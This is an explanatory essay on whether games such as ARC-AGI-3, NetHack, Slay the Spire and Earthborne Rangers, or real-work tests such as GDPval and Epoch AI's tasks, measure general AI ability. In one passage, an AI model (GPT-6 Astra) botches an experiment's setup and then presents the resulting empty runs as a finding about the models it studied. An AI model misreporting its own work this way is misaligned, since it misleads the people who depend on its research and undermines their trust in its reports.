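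The researchers scored GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes the results of this approach as "jagged". The models did very well in areas that depend on knowledge and very badly in some basic ones, especially storing new long-term memories. In a person, that combination would suggest amnesia. These uneven results show why one kind of puzzle, even one that works well for people, can't replace a full battery of tests for a machine.

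Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the battery's equal weights. A system that scored 90% on processing speed and nothing on memory storage would still earn nine points for its speed, though Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. Testing retention takes more than one session but not an interactive environment, since an examiner can give a model some facts on Monday and ask about them on Tuesday. The battery also excludes autonomous agency, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, so a high score would not show how well a system acts on its own initiative. Hernández-Orallo separates abilities further in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, which lists 14 abilities that an AI system might have in any combination.

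### What people bring to a new game

The case for games as tests depends partly on people being unusually good at learning them. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) measured this with 300 people and 90 simple video games. People typically learned a game in a few minutes, or several hundred actions. The researchers compared them with DDQN, a neural network that learns by trial and error, and with their own program, EMPA. Their measure of learning efficiency, like RHAE, combined the number of levels completed with the number of steps taken.

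EMPA learns a game by building a theory of it:

- It represents possible rules as short programs that say what kinds of object exist, what happens when they touch and how the player wins.
- After each observation, it raises the probability of theories that predicted what happened and lowers that of the rest.
- It looks for informative events, such as contact between two kinds of object it has not yet seen touch, and will make a long plan just to bring one about.
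- It tries out plans in a simulation based on its best theory before acting.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat people on roughly two-thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 to solve the first two and never solved the other three. When the researchers replaced EMPA's directed exploration with random moves, it failed badly on many games.

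These games separated people from a simple learner by a huge margin, which the cells with Good and Evil could not do. They also rewarded exploration, as the foundation hoped ARC-AGI-3 would. But EMPA is not a general intelligence. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it wrote its theories in a language designed for describing games of this type. A specialised program can therefore learn new games about as efficiently as people if its designers supply the right prior knowledge.

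People's speed also depends heavily on prior knowledge. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) masked different visual cues that players could use to guess how a game worked. Without some of these cues, the time people needed rose from two minutes to over 20. The most important prior knowledge was general, such as the expectations that the world consists of objects and that things that look alike behave alike.

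Comparing people and machines on a new game therefore measures what each already knows as well as how fast each learns. ARC-AGI-3 bans familiar symbols, but this removes only part of the advantage people get from prior knowledge. Without the rest of that advantage, people might look like slow learners.

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite approach and base the test on human culture. They propose testing AI on all the games that people could invent and enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread them. This replaces universal intelligence's weights, which favour short programs, with weights that favour human interests. They argue that people design games as miniature versions of real activities, so someone who could learn any of them would have most of the skills that life requires.

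As a first step, they had a language model rewrite 100 popular games from the Apple App Store and Steam. People played each draft and asked for corrections. A new game took about 30 minutes to make. They then gave 106 people ten games each, for two minutes per game, and tested seven models. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the software paused the game every second while they chose moves. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, the models received a description of each game.

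The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people. The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games but reached 10–30% of the human level on most of the others. Ying and colleagues used a geometric mean, which a few very low scores can pull down sharply. For example, a model that scored 1% on a third of the games and 25% on the rest would average about 8.5%. Models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules.

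The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which predate the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so the 8.5% is weak evidence of what AI can do now. The games are also less controlled than ARC-AGI-3. Many people have played similar games on their phones for years, so two minutes of play may reflect what they already knew more than what they learned. The researchers want a test of human-like intelligence, so they can reasonably count such knowledge as part of it, but Chollet's definition would exclude it.

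### Ruling out simpler explanations

Researchers who study animals can't give them instructions or assume a shared culture, so they have long had to test intelligence through behaviour. The Animal-AI Olympics, a competition for AI agents, borrowed these researchers' tasks. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes the setting as a small simulated arena where researchers can place seven classes of objects. Entrants did not know the test tasks in advance and had to devise their own training.

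According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), the tasks covered ten categories of animal cognition, and even the best agents did significantly worse than a human child in every category except retrieving food, internal modelling (keeping track of the surroundings) and judging quantities. These agents came well before today's language models, so the gap is mainly of historical interest. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues later revised the platform to make it more engaging for people and harder for AI, and ran newer agents on its 900 tasks (*The Animal-AI Environment*, 2023).

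The more lasting lesson from animal research is that a test needs controls to rule out shortcuts. Suppose an animal watches an experimenter hide food behind one of two screens, and the animal then walks to the correct one. It may remember where the food is, but it may instead have smelled the food or gone wherever the experimenter's hand went last. Comparative psychologists therefore add control tasks in which these shortcuts fail. They can put food that the animal can't reach behind the other screen, so that smell is no guide, or move an empty hand there last. Success on the original task is good evidence of memory only if the animal also passes the controls.

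AI tests often lack such controls. The IQ-test program would have failed a simple one, such as a sequence with a rule that wasn't on its short list. The extra test grids for ConceptARC-style puzzles and the random play on ARC-AGI-3's opening levels were controls of this kind.

Interactive tests make some controls easier, because the examiner has a record of every move and can see whether a player investigated an object or stumbled on the answer. Both interactive tests and static puzzles let an examiner check how much a model depends on familiar cues. The examiner could keep a game's rules and change its appearance, as Dubey and colleagues did with people, or easily swap the digits that stand for colours in an ARC puzzle.

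Controlling for past training is not easy in either format. A psychologist can choose animals that have never seen a task like the one in the experiment, but usually only the developer of a commercial AI model can find out whether it was trained on something similar.

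## Do other games or real work measure general ability better?

Long before ARC-AGI-3, game researchers wanted to test AI on unfamiliar games, and on a much wider range of them. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) proposed restricting Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence to games and adding time limits, so that a laboratory could estimate it.

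Schaul and colleagues did not think skill at any one game showed much general ability. Researchers had once expected progress at chess to produce methods for real-world problems, and it had not. They therefore wanted to sample games from a game description language, in which a short text defines a whole game. Games have a natural score and run quickly, and weak players can make some progress while strong ones still have room to improve.

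In their scheme, an agent has a fixed amount of time for each game and chooses when to switch from practice to a scored phase, after which it cannot go back. Rewarding improvement instead would let an agent gain by playing badly on purpose at first, and counting every attempt would make agents play too cautiously to learn much. ARC-AGI-3 counts every attempt, since RHAE includes every action from the first key press, although the human baseline also includes exploration.

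Schaul and colleagues argued that randomly generated games can rank agents even if most of the games are trivial or impossible, because all agents would do equally well or badly on those and the ranking would depend on the interesting ones. This only works if the sample contains enough interesting games, and the sample in the test with Good and Evil from the same year evidently didn't.

### Competitions with unseen games

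Stanford University ran a general game playing competition in which programs had to play any game they were given the rules for. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this approach more general than AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, because AlphaZero's designers had to build its input and output layers by hand for each game. But Schaul and colleagues pointed out that giving programs the rules favours reasoning over learning.

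The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, came closer to what they wanted. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes agents playing unknown games written in a description language for arcade-style games. By 2020 the collection had more than 180 games, according to *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (2020). In the original planning track, agents could try out moves in a simulator before making them. A later learning track removed the simulator, so agents had to improve by playing a game repeatedly.

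Keeping the games secret stopped developers from tailoring an agent to them, but it didn't produce a clear ranking. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) compared the scores of 23 agents on 49 games and found that different agents did best on different games and none dominated. *Deceptive Games* (2018) tested agents on games whose rewards lead a player away from the best strategy. Every agent was misled by some of these rewards, but not all by the same ones. The choice of games can therefore determine which agent looks most intelligent, even when developers haven't seen any of them.

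Julian Togelius, who co-wrote the 2011 proposal and directs New York University's Game Innovation Lab, is among the best-known sceptics about AI's ability to play games. In a 2026 paper, summarised in NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, he and his colleagues argue that AI's famous victories came from systems each tuned to a single game. After adapting an older game benchmark for language models, he said, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* presents this as a paradox, because the same models can write a playable game from one prompt.

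Togelius and his colleagues propose testing whether a model can win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store without having trained on them. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that an average player needs under ten hours to work out entirely new mechanics.

The broad version of his claim is out of date, since GPT-6 Astra has completed nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. But those games are small and turn-based. Many commercial games are fast or three-dimensional, and success at ARC-AGI-3 is little evidence that a model can play those.

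### Mastering a game and learning it quickly

Google DeepMind's work on Atari games shows that a program can play well without learning quickly. In 2020, its program Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used collection. The last of them, a skiing game, took 78 billion frames, or more than 40 years of play at normal speed. The professional tester who set many of the human scores had practised each game for about two hours. DeepMind's *Human-level Atari 200x Faster* (2022) cut the requirement to 390 million frames, which is still about 75 days of play.

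DeepMind then trained an agent specifically to adapt. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, which acts in a simulated 3D world where the rules change from task to task. AdA can solve many unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people do by using its memory of earlier attempts, with no change to its neural network. It learned to do this by training on a vast number of generated tasks in the same world. In Chollet's terms, AdA needs little experience in a new task because it already has so much prior knowledge.

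SIMA 2, from 2025, gets more of its prior knowledge from outside games, because DeepMind built it on its Gemini language model. DeepMind reported that it could play 3D games it had not trained on. This is better evidence of generality than Agent57's scores, because a single system has to play different games. But it is hard to tell how much of the training text for a model like Gemini covered a given game or similar ones.

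### Pokémon and NetHack

Guides to popular older games are common online, so language models have usually been trained on text about a game before they play it. They have also needed a lot of help. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, but AInauten's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* notes that it was far slower than a person, kept repeating strange mistakes and relied on custom software. That software included separate helpers for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles, two things a player would otherwise have to work out.

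Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet started a public run of *Pokémon Red* in February 2025 with a simpler harness and never finished. Claude and Gemini had different help, so their results don't show that Gemini was the better player. Comparing OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 is more informative because they used the same harness on the same stream. o3 took about 18,000 steps to finish *Pokémon Red*, and GPT-5 took about 6,500, but this mostly shows that GPT-5 was better at a game both models had read about.

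*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) handles the harness more systematically. It tests models on six popular games with separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning, and switches each one on or off. An examiner can then see whether a model fails because, for example, it misreads the screen or forgets what happened, but a model that has read a guide to the game still has an advantage.

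Reading a guide is not enough to play a game well. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, has decades of guides. Yet in the original results of BALROG, a 2024 collection of game tests, the best model made only about 1.5% progress in it. BALROG also reports that models could explain that rotten food was dangerous and then die from eating it. Those models are now very old, so the result doesn't measure current ability, but it shows that playing a game can reveal weaknesses that questions about the game would miss.

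### Slay the Spire

In Slay the Spire, a player builds a deck of cards while climbing a tower, and has to start again after dying. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that the best language models win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest (Chen, 2026, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*). Six months earlier they could barely win at all (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At the highest difficulty, GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.1 and other models struggled in the second half of a run, apparently because they were too cautious, according to a study covered by Fujiwara (2026) in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究*.

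Specialised programs do far better than language models. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes an engine that won 90 of 100 games on a very hard setting. It started with almost no knowledge of the game and played about 13.8 million games against a simulator on a desktop computer. At an hour a game, a person would need more than 1,500 years to play that many. AlphaDefect, a program that plays the sequel, Slay the Spire 2, wins about 80% of the time at difficulty level 10, according to Kaneko (2026) in *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル*. If win rate measured general intelligence, these single-purpose programs would rank above every language model.

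Slay the Spire 2 also offers a rough way to separate what a model learns by playing from what it has already read. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, by ndwang, tested a version of Claude Opus whose training data ended before the game came out. With the Necrobinder, a new character, Claude kept misjudging when an effect called doom would kill an enemy. It had a file for notes, but it never recorded its confusion or set up a test to resolve it. With the Ironclad, a character from the first game, it played noticeably better and got deep into the game's second act.

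This is suggestive, but it rests on a few runs, and ndwang says the Ironclad's mechanics are also simpler. A better experiment would use several old and new characters of similar difficulty. Still, a new character in a familiar game is a good control for what the model saw in training, and the result is easier to interpret than a score on a game whose guides are in the training data.

### Does practice help?

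Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a test based on the obscure board game of the same name, measures learning more directly. Players explore a wilderness with a single deck of cards that serves as their health, remaining time and supply of options. The test gives a model the rulebook and ten playthroughs. The first eight are for practice, and the score is the better of the last two, out of 21 objectives. This is similar to the two-phase test from 2011, except that Epoch AI decides when practice ends.

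Epoch AI also runs each model with only two playthroughs, both scored. The difference between the two results shows how much the practice helped.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports that models' scores stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round to fatigue, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also tried few different decks, although the choice of deck might double the best achievable score. Newer models scored higher than the previous year's, but only because they started higher.

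By October, practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives in one setting, and helped other leading models complete two to three more. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best person. However, only 13 people completed the study, and they were an unusual group, because the benchmark's creators recruited them through their own networks and some already knew the game.

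Part of Astra's success came from a single card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI then banned the card, saying it wanted to measure learning in general, not whether a model could find "one weird trick". The ban is understandable, but discovering an unexpected strategy is also a kind of learning, so a designer who removes such strategies partly decides what counts as intelligence.

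The results also depend on how the software condenses a model's history. In August, changing one setting moved GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's by 12 in the opposite direction. Memory therefore complicates interactive tests in general, not only ARC-AGI-3.

### Real work as the measure

Another option is to stop using games. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. By that definition, he considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there, with important gaps. If this is what people mean by general ability, the natural test is to give a model those tasks.

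*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why ordinary benchmarks can't substitute for real work. Benchmark designers often aim to separate new models from old ones rather than models from people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and AI developers sometimes train for the test.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing legal briefs and nursing care plans. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first round, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's just under half of the time. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields and applies a much tougher standard, which is whether a client would accept the result. The best agent in 2025 met that standard on 2.5% of projects, according to a reader's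 comment on Hong and colleagues' article.

These two results may differ because the freelance projects are often longer and a single defect can make one fail. They also show that real work isn't necessarily interactive. In GDPval, a model receives the request and files together and returns a finished product, so in this respect the task is more like an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle than a game. GDPval doesn't test whether a model can find out what a client wants.

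METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has models do tasks on a computer and reports a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Most of the tasks involve software and the new ones have checkable answers, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do three or four days of any office job.

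Epoch AI has tried to capture the messier parts of work by testing models on tasks from its own work. The October round used 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In one experiment, Astra set the limit on how much the models it was studying could write so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

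Every one of those products would have gone back for revision, so a 65% score does not mean that a model can do 65% of the job. But the average understates progress in one way. Hong and colleagues dropped the clearest case of a task that AI can take over, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

### What success at work leaves out

Performance on real work also depends on more than general ability. An accountant who knows the tax code will do a better tax return than a quicker learner who doesn't. Developers can also train a model intensively on coding or spreadsheets because customers pay for them, so its success at work partly reflects what they chose to train for. In its July report, Epoch AI suggested that AI companies could probably improve their models at Earthborne Rangers too, but had no reason to make it a priority.

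This objection hardly matters to an employer who wants to know whether a model can do a particular job. The employer should test the model on that job, whatever the source of its skill. The objection matters when people use work scores to predict how a model will handle a job that nobody trained it for.

Differences in training may also explain why models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software engineering. An overall score doesn't show such differences, which could matter a great deal in a particular job.

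### Which scores predict performance at work?

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a 17-point gap between two models that roughly tie on the index. Neither model met the employee standard on any task.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's benchmark index | Roughly equal | Roughly equal |
| Epoch AI's own work tasks | 82% | 65% |
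| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 81.2% | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | – | 100% |

ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness puts the two models in the same order as the work tasks do. This is only weak evidence that the games predict useful work better than the index does, because with two models the orders would match half the time by chance. The 17-point gap also comes from a small set of tasks at one organisation. The Provider Adapter score is probably the better evidence of how well a model learns, but it can't help explain the gap because GPT-6.2 Astra has already reached the maximum.

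None of these studies of real work tests whether ARC-AGI-3 predicts job performance better than static puzzles do, and GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out before ARC-AGI-3 fully launched in March 2026. A simple correlation wouldn't answer the question, because newer models tend to do better on almost everything, so nearly any test would appear to predict performance at work. A useful study would take many models released around the same time, run each on both kinds of test, and check which scores better predicted their results on work their developers hadn't trained them for.
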